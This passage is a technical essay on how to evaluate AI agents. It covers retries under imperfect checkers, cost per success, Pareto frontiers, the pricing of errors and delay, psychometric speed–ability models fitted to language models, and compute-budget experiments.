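The first factor is the chance that an accepted answer is right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts any answer. Extra attempts raise only the second, so the success rate on a task cannot exceed a/s. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. A fast agent with a 40% chance of a right answer on each attempt at every task then succeeds 73.3% of the time with three attempts, compared with 78.4% with a perfect checker. Its success rate cannot exceed 87%, however many attempts it makes.

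The damage is worse when the tasks differ in difficulty. The table uses the same checker with the fast agent that solves half the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the rest. Its last column subtracts wrong submissions from right ones, which assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

| Attempts allowed | Right, per 100 tasks | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted | Right minus wrong |
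|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 10.7 | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 48.5 | 14.8 | 36.7 | 33.7 |
| 16 | 48.8 | 42.0 | 9.3 | 6.8 |

After two attempts, the agent has finished nearly all the tasks it can do. Almost all spending after that goes to the remaining tasks, where any answer the checker accepts would be wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They let models retry until a program passed the benchmark's original tests, then ran that program on a much larger set of tests. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost a fixed penalty, and finding no program that passed the original tests scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with the cost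 of attempts set to zero. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

They explain the result with a model of two difficulty levels. For Llama 3.1 8B, they treat 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. On those figures, the first attempt produces an accepted right program 56% of the time and an accepted wrong one 11% of the time. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and the chance that it is easy falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. By the third attempt, an accepted wrong program (21%) is more likely than an accepted right one (15%). *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly reports that the more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more often human experts found that answer to be wrong.

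How soon retries stop being worthwhile depends on the model and the tests. For the Code Llama and Command families, false acceptances rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. HumanEval's original tests are also unusually sparse. With a proof checker, which accepts no false proofs, false acceptances don't limit what retries can achieve.

Retrying may not raise a weak model's accuracy to a strong model's. If 80% of a weak model's accepted answers are right, it can't match a strong model that is right 85% of the time at the first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result, a false-positive rate that climbs from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar's rate is the share of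 wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose the weak model gets 10 programs in 100 right and the strong one gets 90. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger fraction of them.

Adding more checks helps only if the checkers make different mistakes. On a set of 500 MATH problems, a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, and taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points. Strict checking can also discard good work. When Iyengar applied a model-based checker to single attempts at SWE-bench Verified, the success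 rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the checker rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Replacing a suspicious answer is also risky because the new one may be worse. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several retry policies, and the best raised accuracy only from 27.82% to 28.96%, which was not statistically significant.

### Cost per success

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. The expected cost per success is therefore c/p:

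- slow agent: $4 / 0.60 = $6.67
- fast agent: $0.25 / 0.40 = $0.625, or about $0.63

Totals over 100 tasks give the same figures. The slow agent costs $400 and succeeds 60 times, and the fast agent costs $25 and succeeds 40 times.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) build an economic framework on this ratio in *Cost-of-Pass*. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call its justification flawed in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, because a model that is right on 40% of questions won't reliably answer a particular question after two or three attempts. The objection is sound when someone uses the benchmark average to forecast the cost of solving a given task, but not when the ratio only summarizes one attempt at each of many tasks.

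The difference matters once the agent retries. If the fast agent has a 40% chance of success per attempt on every task and stops when it succeeds, its cost per success stays at $0.63 whatever the limit on attempts. If it can solve only half the tasks, it uses every allowed attempt on the other half. Its cost per success then rises to $1.07 with a limit of three attempts and $4.31 with a limit of sixteen.

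Erol and colleagues calculate cost per success separately for each problem, which makes it infinite for a problem the model never solves. To avoid this, they assume that a paid human expert is always available, and they take the cheaper of the model and the expert on each problem. This can reverse a ranking. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, GPT-4o mini solved 15% of problems at $0.00056 per attempt and o3-mini solved 77% at about $0.02. Dividing cost per attempt by success rate makes GPT-4o mini several times cheaper per success. When an expert solves the problems the model can't, the average cost per problem is $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, because GPT-4o mini leaves many more problems for the expert.

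The plain ratio of cost to success also undervalues improvements to agents that are already good. If an agent's spending triples, its success rate must triple to keep the same cost per success, which is impossible if it starts above one third. Going from 60% to 100% would justify spending only 1.67 times as much. This may be why Erol and colleagues found that having models vote three or four times on an answer brought no savings on any of six data sets.

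The ratio also leaves out the cost of finding out which answers are right. When Erol and colleagues told a small model to answer GPQA's multiple-choice questions at random, its cost was $0.00021 per question, against $8.07 for the best model that tried to answer correctly. The random answers have no value unless someone can tell which quarter of them are correct. Erol and colleagues suggest adding a checking cost to every attempt. *NOVA* (2026), which models automated scientific discovery, does this and also subtracts false positives from the number of successes. Adding the checking cost alone can change which of the two hypothetical agents is cheaper per success. If a person has to review each attempt and the review costs more than $7.25, the slow agent becomes the cheaper one, because it needs fewer reviews per success.

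### The same ratio in psychology

The inverse efficiency score from psychology has the same form as cost per success, with response time in place of money. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* credits it to Townsend and Ashby. In its example, a person who takes 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time has a score of 1,000 milliseconds. Researchers hoped the score would allow fair comparisons between people who hurry and people who take care.

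The inverse efficiency score has not worked well. Raymond Bruyer and Marc Brysbaert applied it to existing data sets in 2011, found that it often made results much noisier, and advised against relying on it alone. In 2019, Heinrich Liesefeld and Markus Janczyk tested it on data simulated with the diffusion model and found it very sensitive to the speed-accuracy trade-off it was meant to cancel out. *Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026) traces how the score became popular anyway and concludes that the sources researchers cite for it never endorsed its general use.

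In the earlier diffusion-model example, a person who became more careful raised their accuracy from 73% to 88% but took more than three times as long. Their inverse efficiency score, for which lower is meant to be better, rose from 0.32 to 0.86. The person therefore looks far less efficient, although their capability hasn't changed.

This criticism also applies to agents. Raising an agent's effort setting may increase its cost faster than its success rate, in which case its cost per success gets worse even though it solves more tasks. Cost per success therefore can't measure competence. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found that the psychological score mostly tracked response time and reflected accuracy much less. Cost per success can mostly track cost in the same way. In the AIME results of Erol and colleagues, cost per attempt varied by a factor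 of more than 2,000 between models and accuracy by a factor of about six, so ranking the models by the ratio of the two mostly ranks them by price.

Cost per success is a real average price because it includes the money spent on failures. *Comparing Self-Report vs. Performance Measures of Attentional Control and Efficiency* notes that researchers usually calculate the psychological score using only the time spent on correct answers, although the original idea was to include errors. A score of 1,000 milliseconds calculated that way doesn't correspond to any actual duration. Cost per success suits a buyer who has plenty of tasks to choose from, can recognize a success cheaply and loses nothing beyond the price of a failed attempt.

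### The Pareto frontier and its hull

A Pareto frontier keeps cost and accuracy separate. It excludes an agent only if another agent dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Both hypothetical agents are on the frontier, since one is cheaper and the other is more accurate.

A buyer with many tasks can also divide them at random between the two agents. Sending half to each costs $2.125 per task on average and solves 50%, and varying the split gives any point on the straight line between the agents. Suppose a third agent costs $2 and solves 45%. It is on the frontier because neither of the other agents dominates it. But sending 47% of tasks to the slow agent and the rest to the fast one also costs $2 on average and solves 49%. The convex hull of the frontier is the upper boundary that includes such mixtures, and the third agent lies beneath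 it. Mixing only improves averages over many tasks, so it doesn't help a buyer with a single task or a strict limit on each run.

With a checker, a buyer can do better than random mixing by using a cascade, which runs the fast agent first and sends only its failures to the slow one. If the checker is perfect and free, this costs $0.25 + 0.6 × $4 = $2.65 per task and solves at least the 60% that the slow agent solves alone. Without a good checker, a cascade may not be worth using. Zellinger and Thomson had small models judge their own answers to hard mathematics questions, and found that using the large model alone was usually better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was better at recognizing its own errors.

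The agents on the hull are the ones that win when a buyer scores each agent as its success rate minus a fixed weight times its cost. In *Which Model for Which Role?*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much such linear scores leave out. They tried all 100 ways of assigning ten models to two roles, a planner and a solver, on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which tests whether a system can combine facts from several documents. Fifteen assignments were on the frontier, but linear scores could select only six. Dropping the other nine reduced the hypervolume, the area of the cost–accuracy plot that the frontier matches or beats, by only 0.00066 on a plot with a total area of 1. On all eight benchmarks in the study, the assignments that linear scores could select kept more than 99.9% of the hypervolume. A buyer who can't mix agents and has a fixed budget may still want one of the nine, but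 most buyers would lose little by ignoring them.

An agent can be on the frontier and still be useless. The cheapest agent is always on it unless an equally cheap one solves more tasks, so even a free program that submits only blank answers could qualify. Which agent on the frontier to buy depends on how much the buyer gains from a success and loses from a failure.

Which agents belong on the Pareto frontier is also uncertain. For an agent that solves 60% of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. If twenty agents had the same cost and the same true success rate of 60%, the luckiest would score about 73% on average and keep the other nineteen off the frontier. Testing every agent on the same tasks reduces this problem if the agents tend to fail the same ones, but doesn't remove it.

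To account for the uncertainty, Xie and colleagues subtract a standard error from each agent's estimated quality, add one to its estimated cost, and draw the frontier through the adjusted points. On HotpotQA, at 30% of the cost of a full evaluation, 99% of the assignments their method recommended were truly on the frontier, but it found only 74% of the assignments on the true frontier. A cautious frontier may omit good agents that evaluators haven't tested enough, and they warn that their adjustment guarantees nothing about any particular agent.

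### Putting a price on errors and delay

Zellinger and Thomson choose among agents by reducing each one's performance to a single dollar figure. For each query, they add the cost of running the model, the time taken multiplied by a price of delay, and a price of error if the answer is wrong. They can also add a price for declining to answer. The best model for a particular use is the one with the lowest average total.

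For the two hypothetical agents, let *V* be the value of a success and *L* the loss from a failure. An agent with success rate *p* and cost *c* is worth pV − (1 − p)L − c per task. The slow agent succeeds on 20 more tasks in every 100 and costs $3.75 more per task, so it is the better choice when:

0.20 × (V + L) > $3.75, or V + L > $18.75

This threshold is the price of each extra success and corresponds to the slope of the line between the two agents on the frontier. It is nearly three times the slow agent's average cost per success of $6.67, because that average includes the many tasks the fast agent would have solved for much less.

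Delay can matter more than the agents' prices. The slow agent takes 36 minutes longer, so if waiting costs $1 a minute, the threshold rises from $18.75 to $198.75. Retries also change the threshold. If the fast agent can solve only half the tasks and makes up to three attempts with a perfect checker, it solves 49.6% for $0.53 per task, and the slow agent is worth its price only when V + L exceeds about $33. If the fast agent instead has a 40% chance on every task, the same three checked attempts make it both cheaper and more accurate than the slow agent, so no value of V + L justifies buying the slow one.

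Zellinger and Thomson found that, on difficult MATH questions, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.20, even though they cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as ordinary models. (The abstract gives a lower figure, $0.01.) They conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model, because its price is small compared with the harm from errors. This argument is persuasive for queries that cost a few cents, but less so for agents that cost several dollars per run and take most of an hour. Even in their results, the threshold rose to about $10 or more per mistake when delay was expensive.

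The method depends on knowing what an error costs. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a payout, which gives $333 per error. Elsewhere they round this up to about $1,000. Both figures cover only what the doctor or insurer pays, not the harm to patients who never sue. When the price of an error is this uncertain, they recommend finding the best model for a range of prices, since the same model is often best across much of the range.

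Failures by the same agent can also differ greatly in the harm they do. A run that stops without an answer may waste only the money spent on it, whereas one that deletes a customer's data may do lasting damage while using very few tokens. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) therefore records risk separately from computing and money. The price of the same computing also varies. If an evaluator publishes success rates, token counts and the kinds of failure, readers can apply their own prices, which they can't do with a single dollar score.

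## Speed-and-accuracy models fitted to language models

Researchers can fit van der Linden's hierarchical model of ability and speed to language models by treating each language model as a test taker. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, using the length of a language model's written reasoning in place of response time. Their joint model predicts results better than a model fitted only to right and wrong answers. But it treats long reasoning as a sign of ability, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a high-scoring language model is more competent or only reasons at greater length.

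### Reasoning length in place of response time

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Every token they write takes another round of computing, so the length of the reasoning is a rough measure of test-time compute. Xu and colleagues count the tokens that come before the final answer and use this count where van der Linden uses seconds. For one language model and one question, their equations are:

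P(right) = Φ(aθ + b)

log length = ω − φτ + noise

Here θ is the language model's ability and τ is its speed. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has almost the same S-shaped curve as the logistic formula in ordinary item response theory. For each question, *a* is the discrimination, *b* is the easiness (a higher *b* means that more language models get the question right), ω is the typical log length of the reasoning, and φ sets how strongly length depends on speed.

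Suppose a question has a discrimination of 0.75, an easiness of 0, a typical response length of 2,000 tokens and a φ of 0.5. A language model of average ability and speed has a 50% chance of answering it correctly and a median response length of 2,000 tokens. Ability one standard deviation higher would raise that chance to 77%, and speed one standard deviation lower would raise the median length to about 3,300 tokens. Speed (τ) here means using fewer tokens, so faster hardware shortens the wait for an answer but leaves τ unchanged.

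As in van der Linden's framework, a single correlation, ρ, links ability and speed across the whole population. Ability and speed each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Xu and colleagues prove that the distribution of answers and lengths uniquely determines ρ and all the question parameters, provided that at least three questions distinguish language models by ability, at least three distinguish them by length, and the signs are fixed so that higher ability means more right answers. Even then, θ measures ability at whatever length each language model happened to use, so it still includes the effect of spending.

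Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models, most of them small, with at most about 32 billion parameters. The models answered four sets of competition mathematics problems: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). The researchers used two prompts, one with a worked example, and counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate test taker. After they removed the test takers that got nothing right, 138 remained. They capped the output at 10,240 tokens, which they considered generous because the human solutions in the MATH data set rarely exceed 1,000 tokens.

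### What length adds to the estimates

Xu and colleagues' joint model predicted performance on held-out questions with an error of 0.183, compared with 0.269 for the accuracy-only model. Its results also varied less across five subsets of MATH500, with a variance of 2.01 against 2.34. Both improvements help anyone who wants to predict scores from a short test. But the predictions concern the same language models under the same prompts and cap, so they don't test what would happen if a model had to reason for half as long.

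Agent benchmarks often have few participants, so it matters how well each model works with a small sample. Xu and colleagues estimated the question parameters from 50 test takers and compared them with the full-sample estimates. For discrimination, the distance was 28.8 with the accuracy-only model and 3.9 with the joint model. The accuracy-only estimates were unusable because some questions had almost no right answers or perfectly separated stronger test takers from weaker ones, which sends the estimates toward infinity. With 75 test takers the accuracy-only model was slightly closer, and with 100 the two were nearly equal. Since the true values are unknown, the comparison measures how quickly each method's estimates stabilize as the sample grows, not how accurate they are.

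The gain in precision comes entirely from the correlation between ability and speed. For the ability of one language model whose speed is known, the statistical information is:

information = 1 / (1 − ρ²) + information from the answers

If the correlation is 0, the first term is 1 and length contributes nothing. If it is −0.8, the value Xu and colleagues used in their simulations, the first term is 2.78. The extra 1.78 is equivalent to about five more questions, if each has a discrimination of 0.75 and is perfectly matched to the language model's ability. That gain matters on a 30-question exam but hardly at all on a set of 500. In the simulations, the joint model's advantage shrank as the test got longer.

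### Long reasoning as evidence of ability

On all four benchmarks, the estimated correlation between ability and speed was strongly negative, and it was stronger on the harder benchmarks. The language models that got more questions right also wrote more. The joint model uses this correlation to adjust each ability estimate. Suppose the correlation is −0.8 and no answers have been marked yet. A test taker one standard deviation slower than average would have an expected ability 0.8 standard deviations above average, and one that is one standard deviation faster would have an expected ability 0.8 below. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty, the joint model would give a 97% chance that the slower one is more able.

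This head start shrinks as the test takers answer more questions. If those two test takers gave identical answers to 30 well-matched questions with a discrimination of 0.75, their ability estimates would still be about 0.33 apart, and after 500 such questions they would be about 0.02 apart. Real questions are rarely so well matched, so the gap would usually take longer to close.

Xu and colleagues give an example from AIME25 that involves three models in the Qwen family:

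| Language model | Right answers | Average reasoning length | Order by answers alone | Order by joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15 | 5,168 tokens | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 14 | 5,922 tokens | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 tokens | 3 | 3 |

The Instruct version overtakes the Thinking version, with one fewer right answer and 15% more tokens per question. On a Pareto plot, the Thinking version would dominate both of the others, because it got more questions right with fewer tokens. A buyer or an evaluator who worries about mistaking token use for competence would want an adjustment that penalizes extra tokens, or no adjustment. The ranking by accuracy alone is also uncertain, since a difference of one question in 30 could easily be due to chance.

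Qwen3-32B wrote the most and still came last, which Xu and colleagues offer as evidence that their method doesn't simply reward length. The ranking also depends on which questions a language model solved and on how informative length is for each question. The 10,240-token cap may also have affected the result. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens, so many of its answers probably hit the cap, and the joint model treats those lengths as complete.

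Length can affect the ranking even when accuracy doesn't help separate the language models. Xu and colleagues found several questions that barely distinguished language models by accuracy, often because nearly all of them succeeded or nearly all failed, but clearly distinguished them by length. They consider this an advantage because the joint model gets information from questions where accuracy provides little. But when every language model fails a question, the joint model also gives higher ability estimates to the ones that wrote the most.

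Xu and colleagues give sensible reasons for the design, given its purpose. The joint model describes right answers in the same way as ordinary item response theory, so reasoning length affects the estimate of ability but not its definition. Longer reasoning often improves accuracy, and developers train language models to produce it. They also point out that language models determine the length of their own reasoning, which makes length part of the behaviour under study, unlike an external limit.

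But they go too far in saying that the joint model offers "quantitative insight into the expected marginal gain in ability" from the computing a language model chooses to use. The correlation is across different language models, so it can't show how any one of them would do at another pace. Van der Linden gave the same warning about people. Newer models in the sample, such as QwQ-32B, which its developers trained specifically to reason, write more than older ones such as Llama 2, but they also had better training.

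A language model's longer answers are often less accurate than its shorter ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analyzes 960 answers by Nemotron-4B to AIME 2024 problems, 32 for each problem, and finds that accuracy drops sharply from the shortest fifth to the longest. Part of this drop is presumably because the model reasons longer on hard problems. But among answers of similar length, the wrong ones contained more repeated calculations and more self-contradiction, so some of the extra text was wasted. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) similarly reports that wrong answers were significantly longer than right ones, and that encouraging brevity mostly shortened the wrong ones.

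These findings also cast doubt on the joint model's assumption of conditional independence, which it adopts from van der Linden, replacing time with length. Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that some language models may reason at length on hard questions and still get them wrong, a pattern that a single correlation for the whole population can't represent. They suggest describing the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

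The correlation may not last, either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best reasoning length gets shorter as language models become more capable. If developers move toward models that need fewer tokens, a correlation estimated from the 2025 sample would make the newer models' ability estimates too low. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing ρ at 0, but the ability estimates are then the same as those of the accuracy-only model.

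### The same model at several effort settings

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) treats each language model at each effort setting as a separate test taker. Its benchmark has 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. In one problem, the test taker is given a letter dated 1955 and has to name the building that hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the right response is that the meeting probably never happened.

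Five language models act as judges and award partial credit. Patel and colleagues convert each score into log-odds, *y*, and fit:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + noise

In this equation, *b* is difficulty, as in ordinary item response theory, and γ is the judge's leniency. It has no term for length, so extra reasoning raises θ only if it leads to better answers.

Patel and colleagues tested 11 language models at more than one setting, for a total of 35 combinations. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 units of ability between low and high effort, and GPT 5.4 gained 0.62. These are large differences, since the whole leaderboard spans about three units. On a problem with a discrimination of 1, a gain of 0.92 would lift a score from 50% to about 72%. Gemma 4 31B gained about one unit from turning on reasoning at medium effort. But GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from high to extra-high effort. Most of the ability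 estimates have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05, which makes the margin on a difference about ±0.07. The true effect of that step could therefore be slightly positive or slightly negative.

The gains also depended on the type of problem. Moving from low to medium effort raised ability on spatial and intuitive problems by 0.42 on average, but moving from medium to high added only 0.12 or 0.13. On logical reasoning, the two steps added 0.31 and 0.26. A single rate for converting computing into ability would therefore fit some benchmarks much better than others.

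Patel and colleagues give each language model the same problems at several effort settings, so they can attribute the difference in its ability to the setting. The correlation between ability and speed can't isolate this effect. With these results, an evaluator can compare one model at low effort with another at high effort and see how much of the gap disappears when both use high effort.

An effort setting isn't a budget, though. Each developer decides what "high" means, and one company's high setting may use many more tokens than another's. To draw a capability curve, an evaluator would have to plot each ability estimate against the tokens actually used. One simple way to combine this with a model of length would be to give every language model its own rate of return:

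ability at a setting = ability at low effort + β × log₂(tokens at that setting / tokens at low effort)

If ability rises by 0.9 while token use grows eightfold, β is 0.3 per doubling. GPT 5.4 Pro's tiny final gain suggests that a straight line would soon stop fitting and that the formula would need to level off. But even this crude version separates what a language model gains by using more tokens from the differences between language models. Entering the effort settings into Xu and colleagues' model as unrelated test takers would mix the two in a single correlation.

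GIM's handling of unfinished answers is less certain. At high effort on hard problems, some attempts came back empty or cut off. Patel and colleagues attribute this to infrastructure and treat the answers as missing, a choice that can change a ranking. GPT 5.4 failed to return a proper answer in 2.3% of attempts at extra-high effort, which pulled its raw average below its average at high effort, but its estimated ability was still higher at extra-high effort. Item response theory can allow for the missing questions being harder than average, but not for the possibility that the attempts that broke off were already going badly. This hardly matters when only 2.3% of answers are missing, but it would matter greatly on a benchmark such as Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where most unsuccessful runs ended at the time limit.

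### Whether tokens can stand in for time

Psychometricians use response times because they partly reflect how a person thinks. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this usually isn't true of the delay before an AI system responds, which depends mostly on hardware, network traffic and how the provider groups requests into batches. They are making a wider case that evaluators should state their theory of capability before interpreting scores, and response-time models are one of the theories they consider. For systems that can decide how long to reason, they propose a measure of computing, such as tokens or the number of arithmetic operations, and a formula like van der Linden's:

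log expenditure = demand of the question + φ × deliberation propensity + system effects + noise

Deliberation propensity is how freely a system uses computation in general, so it is roughly the opposite of speed. The term for system effects covers hardware, server load and text-generation settings. Without this term, a language model on a busy server would appear to deliberate a lot. Jo and Wilson hope the formula will help evaluators study speed–accuracy trade-offs in agents, but they don't fit it to data. Their experiments instead examine how sensitive scores are to the wording of questions.

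Token counts avoid most of the trouble with servers, and they seem to reflect how demanding a question is. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning tasks for which they had human response times. Token counts correlated positively with those times for both models on all six tasks at all three effort settings, with correlations ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. Token use also reflected finer differences in difficulty. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder arithmetic, such as sums without and with carrying, the models used more tokens on the harder version.

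Researchers disagree about what this similarity means. The debate began in 2025, when de Varda and colleagues found that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted human response times. Vankov and colleagues objected that language models write long passages even for 2 + 2, and that changing the effort setting hardly affects accuracy, so length could be a habit learned in training. Other critics argued that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces the answer, or that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Hu and Wang reply that a general habit of wordiness wouldn't make length vary with details such as carrying. For measurement, their evidence is good support for using token counts to estimate a question's typical length, ω. Patel and colleagues similarly found that average token use grows roughly exponentially with difficulty.

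The evidence for using token counts to compare the speeds of different language models is much weaker. A pattern across questions within one model doesn't establish that 3,000 of its tokens represent the same amount of work as 3,000 from another model. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on small language models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The small models reproduced the long style, but their token counts had an average correlation of 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the larger models.

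Incidental differences in tokenizers, prompts and repetition also affect length. Xu and colleagues count tokens with each language model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer produces 20% more tokens from the same text, its language model looks 0.36 standard deviations slower on questions with a φ of 0.5. With a correlation of −0.8, that alone raises the model's starting ability by 0.29. Only one of the two prompts included the instruction to be "clear and concise". Xu and colleagues also had to discourage repetition, because some language models otherwise repeated themselves until they reached the cap.

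Hu and Wang also found that GPT-OSS used almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort on arithmetic, and that the changes were modest even on tasks with longer reasoning. They conclude that the effort setting works as an upper limit, while training determines how much the model writes. This may be specific to the GPT-OSS family and to the tasks, many of which were easy enough to finish well below any limit. In Aggarwal and colleagues' desktop tests, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's output more than doubled between low and medium effort. An evaluator who finds no difference in accuracy between two settings should therefore check whether the token counts changed, because the setting may have had no effect.

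### What agents would add

No published model seems to estimate ability and speed together from the runs of multi-step agents. Xu and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and Hu and Wang all studied single responses. An agent's run has more parts, so an evaluator would have to decide which parts to include when measuring the agent's own speed.

*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in code, counts time spent on model responses and tool use but leaves out queues and maintenance pauses. If a run takes 12 minutes, with four spent generating text, six running a test suite and two waiting for a free server, it would count ten. That is fairer than using total elapsed time, but the six minutes of testing could still be due to the agent, if it ran every test after each small edit, or to the project, if its only test takes six minutes. Recording tokens, tool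 time and waiting separately would let analysts estimate the typical tool time for each task and see which agents exceed it.

The scaffold affects both ability and speed. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) handles the effect on ability by giving the language model and the scaffold separate parameters in an item response model. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for 38 language models in 112 combinations with scaffolds. The estimates for the language models correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated from runs that all used the same scaffold, Terminus 2. This is encouraging but isn't a strong test, because the average language model appeared with only about three scaffolds, one of which was Terminus 2, so the two sets of estimates share much of their data. The paper acknowledges that the small number of scaffolds may explain the very high correlation.

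Leaderboard entries have another weakness for this purpose, because developers choose which scaffold to pair with which model. *Corral*, the evaluation framework in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), varies the model and the scaffold independently on a fixed set of tasks. A joint model fitted to such data could estimate how much a scaffold changes success rate and token use. It would also have to allow for scaffolds that help some language models more than others.

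Runs that hit their budget are harder to handle because the joint model can use only the probability that their length exceeds the limit, whereas for a finished run it uses the probability of both the outcome and the length. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that success and length are unrelated once ability and speed are known. This implies, implausibly, that an agent that has used its entire budget is as likely to eventually succeed as it was at the start. If long runs are mostly ones that are going wrong, the model will overestimate what the stopped agents would have achieved with more time.

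Evaluators could test this by letting some of the stopped runs continue. Lotan and colleagues use a related method to predict how many interactions an agent will need. They randomly choose which runs to observe for longer, with known probabilities, and weight each observed failure by one divided by the probability that its run was chosen. If they continue one run in four, each continued run counts four times because it also represents three similar runs they didn't continue. The method avoids the bias that comes from ignoring unfinished runs or treating them all as failures. It would take much less compute than continuing every run, although a small sample with large weights gives noisy estimates.

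Evaluators also need to run each agent more than once on the same task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a single run per task can't show whether an agent's risk of failure rises, stays steady or falls as it gets further into a task. Any of these patterns can produce the same curve of success rate against the time a task takes a person, when combined with different amounts of variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't support several analysts' conclusion that the risk falls.

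Running the same task more than once can help show whether an agent's risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises as the task goes on. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent succeeds on half of the tasks of a certain length. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is 33% if the risk falls in a particular way, 36% if it stays constant, and 43% if it rises. The calculation assumes that runs of the same task succeed or fail independently of each other. Runs launched together may share a server fault, which makes them succeed or fail together and can look like a rising risk. Zhao therefore also compares runs from different batches.

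## Experiments that give the same agent more or less compute

An experiment can measure how an agent performs at different budgets, which a statistical model fitted to results at one budget can't predict. The experimenter keeps the model, scaffold and tasks the same, varies the budget, and plots the success rate at each level to get the agent's capability curve. The UK's AISI has run several of these budget sweeps. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in cybersecurity and mathematics but hardly at all in medicine, and newer models usually gained more than older ones.

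### Drawing a capability curve

An evaluator doesn't need a separate run for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run a large budget and recorded the number of tokens, κ, that the agent had used when it first reached its final score, *s*. The run's score at any smaller budget *t* is then:

score at budget t = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The capability curve is the average of these scores over all runs. Suppose an agent makes five runs, each with a limit of 10 million tokens, and three succeed, after 0.8 million, 3 million and 7 million tokens. Its success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

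A curve drawn this way can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer of each run, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

The low end of the curve may also be too pessimistic. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, points out that a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. An agent that expects 50 million tokens may spend the first 2 million exploring, whereas one told that it has only 2 million might start on a solution at once. The two methods give the same results only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. METR recommends telling agents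 their budget, and considers the size of the effect unknown.

Raising an agent's effort setting, which is separate from its budget, can make an attempt cheaper. In *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, higher effort increased GPT-6 Astra's median output from 90 to 122 tokens per turn, but the average cost of an attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00.

### What larger budgets bought

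McFadyen and colleagues' study covers twelve models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment used three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each agent attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. The researchers added AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which covered an overlapping set of models.

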